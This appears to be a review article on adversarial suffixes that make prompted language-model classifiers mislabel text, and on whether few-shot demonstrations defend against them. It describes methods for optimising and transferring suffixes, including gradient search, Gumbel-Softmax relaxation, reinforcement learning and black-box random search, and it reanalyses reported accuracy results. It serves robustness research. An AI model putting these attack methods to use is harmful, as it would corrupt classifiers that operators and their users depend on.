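# Few-shot demonstrations as protection against adversarial prompt suffixes in language-model classifiers

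## How a prompted language model classifies text

Text classification means sorting documents into fixed categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. This used to require a model trained on thousands of labelled examples of that one task. A general language model can do it from a prompt because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. An operator writes out the task, adds the document, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the category names. The operator often includes a few solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call demonstrations, or shots.

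Prompted classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial suffixes, short strings that someone who controls the document can append to make the model answer wrongly without changing the correct label. A universal suffix works on many documents, and often on several tasks or models. Some researchers report that demonstrations reduce the effect, which would make them a defence that takes very little extra effort, since many operators already use them.

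Demonstrations sometimes reduce the damage that an adversarial suffix does to a prompted classifier when the attacker made the suffix on another model. They are not a dependable defence, especially against an attacker who can tamper with the demonstrations.

### The parts of the prompt

In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, set out the vocabulary still in use. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as the operator chooses to fit in. A 4-shot prompt has four solved examples. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

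The parts of a classification prompt come in a fairly standard order. *ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the instruction first, then the demonstrations, then the input. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) tests the same suffixes with zero and with four demonstrations. It places the suffix between the input and a fixed answer prefix, a phrase that signals that the label comes next. With an invented film review, the full prompt is as follows.

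| Part | Example | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the review is positive or negative. | Operator |
| Demonstrations | "The plot drags." The answer is: negative. "A warm, funny film." The answer is: positive. | Operator |
| Input | "I would happily watch it again." | Outsider |
| Suffix | (a few added tokens) | Attacker |
| Answer prefix | The answer is: | Operator |
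| Label word | positive / negative | Nobody: the model scores both |

The suffixes in this research are short and mostly make no sense as English. In experiments by Soor and colleagues, they were four to ten tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

### From label words to a label

After the answer prefix, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The operator looks up only the label words, so the model does not have to generate any text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) classifies sentiment by comparing the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative". *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method, in which the operator assigns each class a word, scores each word given the whole prompt, and picks the class with the highest score. The scores are usually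 log-probabilities, where zero means certainty and more negative numbers mean less likely words. If a label word consists of several tokens, its score is the sum of their log-probabilities.

Spelling complicates classification because different spellings of the same answer, such as "yes", "Yes" and "yes.", compete for probability, which sums to one across all continuations. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked which North American nation has the most people. The model ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A." because that rare spelling has so little probability.

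To allow for different spellings of a label, classifiers usually list several and add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. If "positive" has probability 0.15 and "Positive" has 0.07, the label has probability 0.22 and a log-probability of about −1.5. The predicted label is the one with the highest summed score. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025), a closely related paper that attacks the same three models on the same five tasks, states this rule explicitly.

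A model also favours some label words before it has seen any input, a preference called the label prior. Zhao and colleagues measured it by putting "N/A" in place of the review in a prompt with two demonstrations. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas a neutral classifier would have split the probability evenly between the labels. Part of that preference comes from the demonstrations, which add their own biases.

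One way to correct for the prior is to score each label again with the input removed, then divide the first score by the second. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* did this on three question-answering datasets, dividing the probability of each answer by its probability after the bare string "Answer: ". Holtzman and colleagues extended the method by using a short stub fitted to each task. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, this raised the zero-shot accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.5% to 80.0%. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, it lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 58.5% to 53.5%.

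Soor and colleagues use the same subtraction to measure an attack. Their null prompt, the prompt without the input, consists of the answer prefix alone. The calibrated log-probability, CalLogP for short, is

CalLogP = log P(correct label | full prompt) − log P(correct label | null prompt)

where each P is already summed over spellings. A value of zero means that the full prompt has made the correct label no likelier than it was after the bare prefix. A value of 2.3 means that it has made the label ten times likelier. Soor and colleagues average the figure over all test inputs.

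The null prompt contains no suffix, so its score is the same before and after an attack, and subtracting the clean CalLogP from the attacked one cancels it. The change in CalLogP therefore equals the change in the log-probability of the correct label. It does not include the competing label's log-probability, although the prediction depends on both.

Invented numbers for the film review, whose correct label is "positive", show what can happen:

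| Log-probability of | Null prompt | Full prompt, no suffix | Full prompt with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive (correct) | −6.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| negative | −6.5 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Prediction | | positive | negative |
| CalLogP | | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Without the suffix, the log-probability of "positive" is 1.0 higher than that of "negative", so the model classifies the text correctly. CalLogP is −1.5 minus −6.0, or 4.5. The suffix raises the log-probability of "positive" by 0.5 and that of "negative" by 1.9. "Negative" now leads by 0.4, so the prediction flips, even though CalLogP has risen to 5.0. CalLogP reflects the rise in the probability of "positive" from 0.22 to 0.37, but not the larger rise in the probability of "negative" from 0.08 to 0.55. Taken alone, it would suggest that the attack had strengthened the correct prediction.

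Both labels can rise in probability because, before the attack, about 70% of the probability lay on words that were neither label. A newer kind of commercial classifier, the typed decision model, divides all the probability among the allowed options. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as a model that converts a score for each option into a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. With two options, one can therefore gain only what the other loses. This makes confidence easier to interpret, but a suffix can still change the model's answer. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found that one suffix per dataset flipped such a model's label for 43% of unseen documents, while a neutral note flipped none.

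CalLogP is also hard to compare between prompts with and without demonstrations. On SST-2, the clean CalLogP of TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, falls from 5.11 with no demonstrations to 0.08 with four, while its clean accuracy rises from 0.45, slightly below chance, to 0.86. Soor and colleagues interpret the low four-shot values as a sign of better calibration, with less reliance on the label prior.

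A more mundane explanation is possible, because the paper does not specify whether the 4-shot null prompt keeps the demonstrations. If it does, the label words are likely even without an input, since every demonstration ends in one, and adding the input can raise their probability only slightly. That alone would pull CalLogP towards zero. Changes in CalLogP under attack avoid this problem as long as the number of demonstrations stays fixed, because the null score cancels whether or not the null prompt keeps the demonstrations.

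### What the attacker can reach

In most deployments, an outsider controls only the input. A spammer, for example, can word a message freely but cannot see or edit the filter's prompt. He and colleagues study a more restricted attacker, who also has no access to the model's internals and cannot send it trial queries. Their attacks insert several kinds of text into the input and still reach a success rate of up to 95.3% on sentiment classification with demonstrations in the prompt. They measure success as the percentage-point drop in recall, which is the share of truly negative reviews that the model labels negative.

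The suffixes of Soor and colleagues also change only the input, but making them requires more access, because the optimisation uses a model's gradients. The seen model is the one on which an attacker optimises a suffix, which is Qwen2-1.5B in the main experiments. Transfer is the suffix's effect on any other model. It matters because an attacker can download a small open model and optimise suffixes on it in private.

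Other attackers can alter the demonstrations, for instance where an operator copies them from a public source. Wang and colleagues change characters and words in the demonstrations and leave the input alone. With eight demonstrations, this lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.8% to 1.8% on DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) append suffixes to the demonstrations and leave the instruction and input unchanged. Their attacker publishes the model and has full access to it. Since these attacks work through the demonstrations, it makes little sense to ask whether demonstrations protect the classifier, only whether adding clean ones repairs the damage.

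An attacker who cannot change the demonstrations may still know them and optimise a suffix with them in place. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines it as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, by someone who knows that defence. The argument for requiring adaptive attacks is that older attacks were developed against older defences and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons, even though just as many harmful inputs exist as before. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls an evaluation without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

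The objection applies to the reported protection because Soor and colleagues trained each suffix once, with no demonstrations in the training objective, and then applied it at both zero and four shots. A weaker effect at four shots could equally mean that demonstrations make a model harder to mislead or that the suffix was applied to a prompt it was not trained for.

### What counts as protection

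An operator who hears that demonstrations protect a classifier probably takes it to mean higher attacked accuracy, or more correct labels during an attack. A researcher may mean a smaller drop from clean to attacked accuracy, which separates the suffix's effect from the classifier's general quality. Some claims concern confidence, the probability the model still gives the correct label, which CalLogP is meant to track. The results for TinyLlama on SST-2, with a 4-token suffix made on Qwen2-1.5B, show how much these three measures can diverge.

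| | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Attacked accuracy | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Drop | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Change in CalLogP | +0.45 | −0.92 |

Under attack, the classifier's accuracy is 0.79 with four demonstrations and 0.43 with none. However, the suffix lowers accuracy three times as much with the demonstrations as without them. The zero-shot classifier was guessing, so a suffix could hardly make it worse. The demonstrations made it a good classifier, which left more accuracy for the suffix to remove. As a share of clean accuracy, the losses are closer, at about 5% with no demonstrations and 8% with four. The demonstrations are plainly worth having for anyone running this classifier, but these results are poor evidence that demonstrations counteract suffixes.

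When the attacker edits the demonstrations, adding more of them can likewise raise attacked accuracy while widening the drop from clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B's attacked accuracy on SST-2 rises from 40.0% with one demonstration to 45.8% with four. Clean accuracy rises more, from 69.0% to 81.8%, so the drop grows from 29.0 points to 36.0. With eight demonstrations, attacked accuracy falls back to 40.2% and the drop reaches 52.0 points.

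Studies compute attack success rates differently, so the figures are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and get 41.9% for the one-demonstration case. He and colleagues subtract recall after the attack from recall before it, for the one class that the attacker wants to hide. Subtracting accuracies in the same way would give 29.0 percentage points for Wang and colleagues' results. A weak classifier limits how large this drop can be, so He and colleagues also report the drop as a share of recall before the attack.

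Confidence is the least reliable of the measures, because Soor and colleagues contradict themselves about which direction of change indicates a stronger attack. They define CalLogP so that a large negative change means a more effective attack, which follows from the formula. But in discussing the results, they treat positive changes as the mark of a stronger attack, and the negative changes at four shots as a sign that demonstrations offset it. According to the formula, the −0.92 in the table means that the correct label lost more than half its probability, on a logarithmic average. Under the interpretation in their discussion, it would instead be a sign that the attack was weakened.

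A likely source of the confusion is the measure used in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models*, calibrated cross-entropy. It is CalLogP with the sign reversed, so an increase means harm. Soor and colleagues slip into using that name when they compare their method with earlier ones. If their table of changes holds cross-entropies, their discussion is right and the column heading is wrong. We cannot tell from the printed numbers whether it does, so the case for protection has to rest on the accuracy figures.

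## How an adversarial suffix is found and why its position matters

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2's, allows about 5 × 10²⁰ different four-token suffixes. An attacker can't try them all, so they need a search method and a score to guide it.

### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Wallace, Feng and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) that one short string, called a trigger, can push a model towards a chosen prediction on any input from a dataset. For classification, a single word could be enough. They tested triggers on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Triggers cut accuracy on the implication pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The search needed full access to one model, but the triggers also worked on others.

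Attackers search for a suffix using gradients. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as each number changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two embeddings estimates the effect of swapping one token for the other. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient were (2, −1). Replacing a token at (0.1, 0.3) with one at (0.4, 0.1) would raise the error by about 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.8. The estimate holds only for small changes, and a token swap is a large one, so attackers use it to shortlist candidates, then test them by running the model.

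*AutoPrompt* (2020), by Shin and colleagues, used this search to improve a model's performance on a task by looking for tokens that raise the probability of the correct label. Computing the shortlist of candidate tokens takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the model. Reversing the sign of the objective turns the method into an attack, which is why later papers on suffixes use it as a point of comparison.

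### What the attacker maximises

Soor and colleagues published two ways of learning universal suffixes in December 2025. One is the Gumbel–Softmax method, whose suffixes they tested with zero and with four demonstrations. The other appears in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025), which has only zero-shot tests. Both maximise the same calibrated loss. For a correct label with several spellings s, it is

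loss = −log Σₛ [ P(s | full prompt with suffix) / P(s | null prompt) ]

averaged over training examples from all five tasks. With a single spelling, this is CalLogP with the sign reversed. With several, it differs slightly from CalLogP, because it divides by the null probability spelling by spelling before adding up.

Dividing by the null probability corrects for the label prior, so a suffix cannot receive a high score just because the correct label was already unlikely.

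During the search, the correction affects the choice of suffix only by changing the relative weight of a label's different spellings, which is a smaller effect than this argument suggests. The null prompt contains no suffix, so its score is the same for every candidate suffix. If a label has only one spelling, dividing by the null probability adds the same constant to every candidate's loss and leaves their ranking unchanged.

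Suppose "yes" has probability 0.20 after the null prompt and 0.40 after the full prompt, while "Yes." has 0.01 and 0.05. The ratios are 2 and 5, so the rarer spelling contributes most of the sum, even though it has only a ninth of the label's probability after the full prompt. An attacker therefore gains little by suppressing only the most common spelling.

A suffix can still replace one blanket preference with another. If it makes the model answer "no" to everything, the loss rises on every example whose correct answer is "yes", and the attacker probably gains overall if most examples are of this kind. Detecting this would require scoring the labels after a prompt that keeps the suffix but omits the input, which neither method does.

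The Gumbel–Softmax method bans label words from the suffix, so the suffix cannot simply state the wrong answer. The reinforcement-learning paper mentions no such ban.

### Two ways to search

Gradient methods work best on quantities that can change gradually, but tokens are discrete. For each position in the suffix, the Gumbel–Softmax method therefore keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The model then receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings instead of the embedding of a single token. A small change in the scores makes a small change in this average, so the optimiser can adjust every position at once.

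The weight of token v at position k is

P(k,v) = exp[(w(k,v) + g(k,v)) / τ] / Σᵤ exp[(w(k,u) + g(k,u)) / τ]

where w is the score, g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. The noise makes each blend resemble a random draw, which keeps the search from settling too early on one token. The temperature sets how close the blend comes to a single token. Without noise, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, they get 0.98, 0.02 and almost nothing.

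When training ends, the attacker removes the noise and keeps the highest-scoring token at each position. The optimiser measured damage only on blends of tokens, so some of the effect can disappear when the suffix is converted to real tokens. Soor and colleagues explain the weak results of soft prompt tuning, an older method that optimises vectors not tied to real tokens, in the same way. After they converted its vectors to tokens, the method changed CalLogP a good deal but did not reliably lower accuracy.

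The reinforcement-learning method works with real tokens throughout. Its policy is a table of token probabilities for each position in the suffix. The program draws complete suffixes from the table, adds them to a batch of examples and uses the calibrated loss as the reward. Tokens from suffixes that score above the recent average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how much the table can change in one update, so one suffix that happens to score well cannot dominate the search.

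The Gumbel–Softmax method needs gradients, so it requires a copy of the model's weights. The reinforcement-learning method treats the model as a black box and uses only the probabilities it returns for the label words and the suffix.

The search penalizes suffixes that have a low probability, as does the Gumbel–Softmax method. The theory is that bizarre strings exploit quirks of one model and fail on others. The penalty did not produce readable text.

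### Zero-shot results of the reinforcement-learning method

Without demonstrations, a four-token suffix lowered Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy by 14 percentage points on SST-2 and by 46 points on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. The other tasks are RTE (whether a passage implies a statement), BoolQ, and PIQA (which of two ways of doing something physical makes sense). Qwen2-1.5B is also the seen model, so these figures involve no transfer. The last three columns give the change in accuracy for each kind of four-token suffix.

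| Task | Clean accuracy | Reinforcement learning | Universal trigger | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.89 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| RTE | 0.83 | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| MRPC | 0.74 | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| BoolQ | 0.70 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| PIQA | 0.65 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.04 |

The new method reduces accuracy the most on every task except PIQA, where the universal trigger reduces it four times as much. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two 2025 papers report different results for the older methods. In the Gumbel–Softmax paper, a universal trigger of the same length on the same model reduces accuracy by at most 0.03 on any of the five tasks, while the table shows reductions of up to 0.21. Each paper's results come from a separate rerun of the 2019 method, and the outcome evidently depends heavily on the details of the rerun.

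Longer suffixes are not consistently stronger. Increasing the length from four tokens to ten raises the drop on SST-2 to 0.21 but slightly reduces the drop on MRPC, to 0.43.

With the suffix, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on MRPC is 0.28, far below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, so the suffix must do more than confuse the model. About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, which means a model that answered "no" to every pair would be right about a third of the time, close to 0.28.

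The results for the other two models suggest the same thing. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, loses exactly 0.46 on MRPC and 0.15 on RTE under each of six suffixes, three made on Qwen2-1.5B and three on Phi-1.5. TinyLlama loses the same two amounts under all three suffixes made on it. Nine suffixes probably would not produce identical drops unless each made the model give the same answer to nearly every input. The reinforcement-learning paper does not break the predictions down by label, so this remains an inference. If it is right, these suffixes work largely by shifting the model's overall preference between labels, and their effect depends little on the particular input.

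The transfer results also show the mismatch between CalLogP and accuracy that the invented film review illustrated. On MRPC, the four-token suffix made on Qwen2-1.5B lowers Phi-1.5's accuracy by 0.46, even though the calibrated loss falls by 0.22. That fall means the correct label became about a quarter more likely, averaged on a log scale. On BoolQ, the same suffix raises TinyLlama's loss by 0.95, which cuts the correct label's probability by about 60%, yet accuracy rises by 0.07. The loss that the attacker maximises is therefore only loosely tied to errors. An attacker using a score based on the gap between the labels would probably find stronger suffixes, so these drops are better read as a lower bound on the models' weakness.

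### Why the end of the input is a strong position

All of these suffixes sit between the input and the answer prefix, almost at the end of the prompt. The models process text from left to right and take their prediction from the internal state at the last token. Information from earlier tokens reaches that state through attention, which computes a weighted average at each layer:

output at the last token = Σₜ αₜ vₜ

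Here vₜ is a vector computed from token t, and the weights αₜ sum to one. Text near the end has two possible advantages. The model processes it after the whole input, so its vectors can combine the suffix with the input's content, whereas the vectors for text at the start cannot depend on what follows. Models may also give more attention to nearby tokens, although each layer links the last token directly to every earlier one. However, the architecture alone does not determine which position has more influence, because text at the start can affect how the model processes everything after it.

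He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tested the effect of position. They trained Pythia-1.4B, an open 1.4-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews from IMDB. They then used a gradient-guided search to place the same number of adversarial tokens at the end of a review, 90% of the way through it, or at the start. Attack success is the share of 100 reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The last column shows the result after adversarial training, in which a small added component learns to undo simulated attacks on the model's internal states.

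| Position of the added tokens | Attack success, no defence | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| End | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 90% of the way through | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Start | 0.26 | 0.24 |

When no defence is used, moving the adversarial tokens from the end to the start cuts the attack's success by almost three quarters. Tokens placed 90% of the way through are already much weaker than those at the end.

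These figures probably overstate the advantage of the end position in a prompted classifier. He, Lin and colleagues attached a separate classification layer to Pythia-1.4B instead of having the model choose between label words. That layer reads the internal state at the final token, which the attacker controls when the attack comes last. In a prompted classifier, the answer prefix follows the suffix, so the suffix can act only through attention. Its effect might lie between the 0.58 and the 0.97, but the experiment did not include that arrangement.

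In the same work, a defence that corrected only the final token's state left attack success at 61%, while correcting the last 20 tokens reduced it to 26%. This suggests that much of the damage reached the final token from its neighbours through attention. The same path exists in a prompted classifier, so the comparison is probably useful.

An attack at the end of a review can succeed with almost no optimisation. He, Lin and colleagues also appended random tokens, trying many draws for each review. This flipped 73% of reviews for Pythia-1.4B, 93% for Llama-3.1-8B and 98% for Qwen-2.5-3B. They did not try random tokens elsewhere in the review, so the results do not show whether the end position is especially vulnerable or these classifiers are fragile in general.

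Even if attention carries the effect, attention weights only partly reveal which attacks succeed. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) studied attacks that make chat models comply with harmful requests, and found that the attention given to the added text depends on both layer and position. Text added at the end receives more attention in the later layers. Text added at the start receives little attention in most layers and more in the early ones, yet the attacks still succeed.

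Neither position was best for every model in that study, which is further evidence against the end being the strongest position in general. The attention measurements cover only successful attacks, so they cannot show that more attention makes success more likely. It is also unclear whether they apply to classification, where the model only has to score a few label words.

In a few-shot prompt, the suffix is closer to the answer than any demonstration is. From position alone, one would expect the demonstrations to be at a disadvantage, and the Gumbel–Softmax suffixes do still lower accuracy in most four-shot tests. An operator can also control the order of the demonstrations, for instance by placing clean ones before or after altered ones.

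### A commercial classifier in 2026

The three models in the 2025 papers have at most about 1.5 billion parameters and are old by the standards of late 2026. TypeSafe's Jev, the typed decision model that Liu and colleagues attacked, is a newer commercial product with the same weakness. Developers send it a question and a document in separate fields. TypeSafe doesn't expose its weights or gradients, so Liu and colleagues searched using only the probabilities it returns, repeatedly making small random edits to the best suffixes found so far.

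They took care that the suffix could not change the correct answer. For example, if the question was whether a news item was about sport, they banned words such as "team" and "league" from the suffix. They left film reviews out of their totals because added words can change a review's sentiment even when subject words are banned. The SST-2 results of both 2025 methods are uncertain for the same reason. A ban on label words still allows other negative words, so some of the apparent errors on SST-2 may be reasonable readings of the altered text.

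The universal suffixes flipped Jev's answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents across nine datasets (43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 49%). The correct answer was "yes" for all 264, and Jev had given it a probability of at least 0.8, which excluded borderline cases. The tests did not cover flips from "no" to "yes". The flip rate ranged from 10% on news items and on scientific abstracts to 67% on patent abstracts.

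Length did not protect documents from the attack. A 14-token suffix flipped the classification of half of a set of full scientific papers averaging 2,831 tokens. If a model gave every token equal attention, such a suffix would receive about 0.5% of the total, so its influence must be far out of proportion to its length.

Suffixes also carried over to questions they weren't optimised for. Across 72 pairings of a suffix with a different dataset, the average flip rate was 18%. The suffix found on full scientific papers flipped the classifier's answer for 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets, with questions on topics such as sport and chemistry.

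The evidence suggests that the suffixes do not work by getting Jev to obey instructions hidden in the document. Plain commands to give the wrong answer flipped no decisions in 10,240 paired tests on emails. Liu and colleagues then altered the successful suffixes to see which parts mattered. On a second run, the intact suffixes flipped the decision for 46% of the documents.

| Change to the suffix | Documents flipped |
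|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Label word replaced by its opposite | 3% |
| One recurring word that is not a label removed | 4% |
| Label word removed | 0% |
| Tokens shuffled | 0% |
| Label word alone | 0% |

The effect thus depends on the exact words and their order. Liu and colleagues conclude that Jev responds to a surface pattern that resembles a question about the label, and treats it as evidence about the question the developer asked. The table does not show that such patterns are rare, because the search had tuned each suffix as a whole and almost any edit was likely to make it worse. An attacker whose suffix stopped working could search for another.

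Changes to the operator's part of the prompt had mixed effects. Adding an instruction to treat the document as untrusted cut the number of flipped documents on four datasets from 42 to 7. On the other five, nearly every document flipped, and the overall flip rate rose to 59%. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to words in the instruction that happened to complete the pattern in the suffix. On the same five datasets, the original suffixes flipped none of 150 documents when the prompt asked Jev to choose between named options instead of judging whether a statement was true. But when Liu and colleagues searched for new suffixes against the named options on two of these datasets, the ones they found flipped 22 of 60 documents.

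An adversarial suffix can depend closely on the form of the prompt the attacker optimised it for. Adding demonstrations changes that form, so a suffix optimised without them may do less damage for that reason alone.

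## Accuracy under attack with zero and with four demonstrations

The main evidence that demonstrations protect a classifier comes from a single experiment. Soor and colleagues trained Gumbel–Softmax suffixes of four, six and ten tokens on Qwen2-1.5B, then tested them on five tasks against that model and two unseen models, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama. They ran each attack with no demonstrations and with four, for a total of 45 comparisons.

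The paper's accuracy figures support its conclusions that demonstrations "partly offset the adversarial bias" and "protect unseen models" in only some comparisons. The suffix reduced accuracy less with four demonstrations than with none in 20 of the 45 comparisons, more in 22 and by the same amount in 3. Accuracy during the attack was higher with four demonstrations in 16 comparisons, lower in 26 and unchanged in 3.

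The three models behaved quite differently. These are averages over the five tasks and three suffix lengths:

| Model | Clean, no demonstrations | Attacked, no demonstrations | Clean, four demonstrations | Attacked, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (seen) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TinyLlama | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

On Qwen2-1.5B, the average drop grew from 12 percentage points to 21. On Phi-1.5 it shrank from 19 points to 7, and on TinyLlama it changed little, from 12 to 10. Three quarters of the improvement on Phi-1.5 comes from one task, MRPC, where the model's answers probably did not depend on the input.

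### The seen model

| Task on Qwen2-1.5B | Clean, no demonstrations | Drop with 4 / 6 / 10 tokens | Clean, four demonstrations | Drop with 4 / 6 / 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.172 / 0.164 / 0.117 | 0.76 | 0.298 / 0.282 / 0.127 |
| RTE | 0.83 | 0.055 / 0.008 / 0.016 | 0.83 | 0.179 / 0.139 / 0.056 |
| MRPC | 0.77 | 0.281 / 0.148 / 0.242 | 0.79 | 0.373 / 0.460 / 0.290 |
| BoolQ | 0.74 | 0.164 / 0.125 / 0.109 | 0.68 | 0.298 / 0.282 / 0.127 |
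| PIQA | 0.64 | 0.063 / 0.055 / 0.047 | 0.65 | 0.083 / 0.083 / 0.032 |

In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the suffix lowers accuracy more with four demonstrations than with none, and accuracy under attack is also lower. The exception is the ten-token suffix on PIQA. On SST-2, the four-token suffix lowers accuracy from 0.91 to about 0.74 without demonstrations, and from 0.76 to about 0.46 with them, which is slightly worse than guessing.

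RTE gives the fairest comparison because Qwen2-1.5B's clean accuracy there is 0.83 with or without demonstrations. Under the four-token suffix, accuracy is 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.65 with them. Under the six-token suffix, it is 0.82 without them and 0.69 with them. On MRPC, demonstrations slightly raise clean accuracy but still make the drop under attack larger at every suffix length. The larger drops are therefore not just a result of demonstrations making the model a worse classifier on clean inputs.

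Soor and colleagues nevertheless write that "the attack weakens" in these 4-shot tests. They base this on CalLogP and concede that accuracy still falls, but they don't mention that it usually falls further than with zero demonstrations.

Soor and colleagues describe no training with demonstrations in the prompt, yet their suffixes did more damage when demonstrations were present. This is the opposite of what one would expect if suffixes worked only in the kind of prompt they were trained for. An attacker who trained with demonstrations could presumably do at least as much damage.

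Most of the extra damage comes from the two shorter suffixes. Averaged over the tasks, the drop grows from 0.15 to 0.25 for four-token suffixes and from 0.10 to 0.25 for six-token ones, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for ten-token ones. A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom but also makes the search harder. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, also found that a longer suffix did less damage, using a newer search method on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. A 32-token suffix cut the model's average score on nine benchmarks by 66.5 points, while a 64-token suffix cut it by only 26.1.

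Adding demonstrations lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 0.91 to 0.76, almost as large a drop as the four-token suffix caused on its own. This is odd, because demonstrations are supposed to improve accuracy. The particular demonstrations used may explain the drop. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports that reordering the same three demonstrations changed classification accuracy by about 17 percentage points, which is enough to account for it.

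Such a large effect looks unusual compared with other measurements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tried ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is closely related to the model used here, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across orders and 1.5 points across sets. However, their prompts had at least eight demonstrations, and accuracy may well vary more with four.

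Soor and colleagues do not say how they chose their four demonstrations or whether they tried more than one set. An operator who checked accuracy on labelled data would probably have noticed the problem on SST-2 and tried another set or order. In the classification tests by Li and colleagues, trying 16 to 32 orders on labelled data was enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy. A better set might also have given higher accuracy under attack, but nobody has tested this with these suffixes.

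### Phi-1.5 and the majority class

| Task on Phi-1.5 | Clean, no demonstrations | Drop with 4 / 6 / 10 tokens | Clean, four demonstrations | Drop with 4 / 6 / 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.71 | 0.289 / 0.289 / 0.289 | 0.73 | 0.238 / 0.242 / 0.222 |
| RTE | 0.57 | 0.141 / 0.141 / 0.141 | 0.53 | 0.036 / 0.044 / 0.040 |
| MRPC | 0.73 | 0.453 / 0.453 / 0.453 | 0.69 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 |
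| BoolQ | 0.69 | 0.008 / 0.141 / 0.055 | 0.71 | 0.079 / 0.103 / 0.071 |
| PIQA | 0.48 | 0.008 / 0.008 / 0.008 | 0.48 | 0.008 / 0.008 / 0.008 |

The strongest evidence for protection comes from comparing results with zero and four demonstrations. With four, the attack reduces accuracy by less in 10 of the 15 comparisons, by more in 2 and by the same amount in 3. Accuracy under attack is higher in 11 and lower in one. On MRPC, a 45-point drop disappears, and Soor and colleagues say that the task "becomes resistant".

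A model that gives every input the same answer would also look resistant. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that 68.4% of the 408 pairs in MRPC's validation set are paraphrases. Answering "yes" to every pair would therefore score 0.684, almost the same as the 0.69 that Phi-1.5 scores with four demonstrations, with or without a suffix.

The zero-shot numbers strengthen the suspicion. To three decimals, every zero-shot change in accuracy that Soor and colleagues report for their suffixes is a multiple of 1/128, so they almost certainly tested on 128 items per task. If 93 of the 128 MRPC pairs were paraphrases, a model that always answered "yes" would score 93/128, or 0.73, and one that always answered "no" would score 35/128, or 0.27. The difference is 58/128, or 0.453, which is exactly the drop under all three suffixes.

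RTE follows the same pattern. If "yes" were correct for 73 of 128 items, a switch from constant "yes" to constant "no" would lower accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43. That drop is 18/128, or 0.141, which again matches the reported figure for every suffix. The majority answer might instead be "no", but the opposite switch would give the same drop. TinyLlama's clean zero-shot accuracy is also 0.73 on MRPC and 0.57 on RTE, as it would be if both models gave one constant answer on each task.

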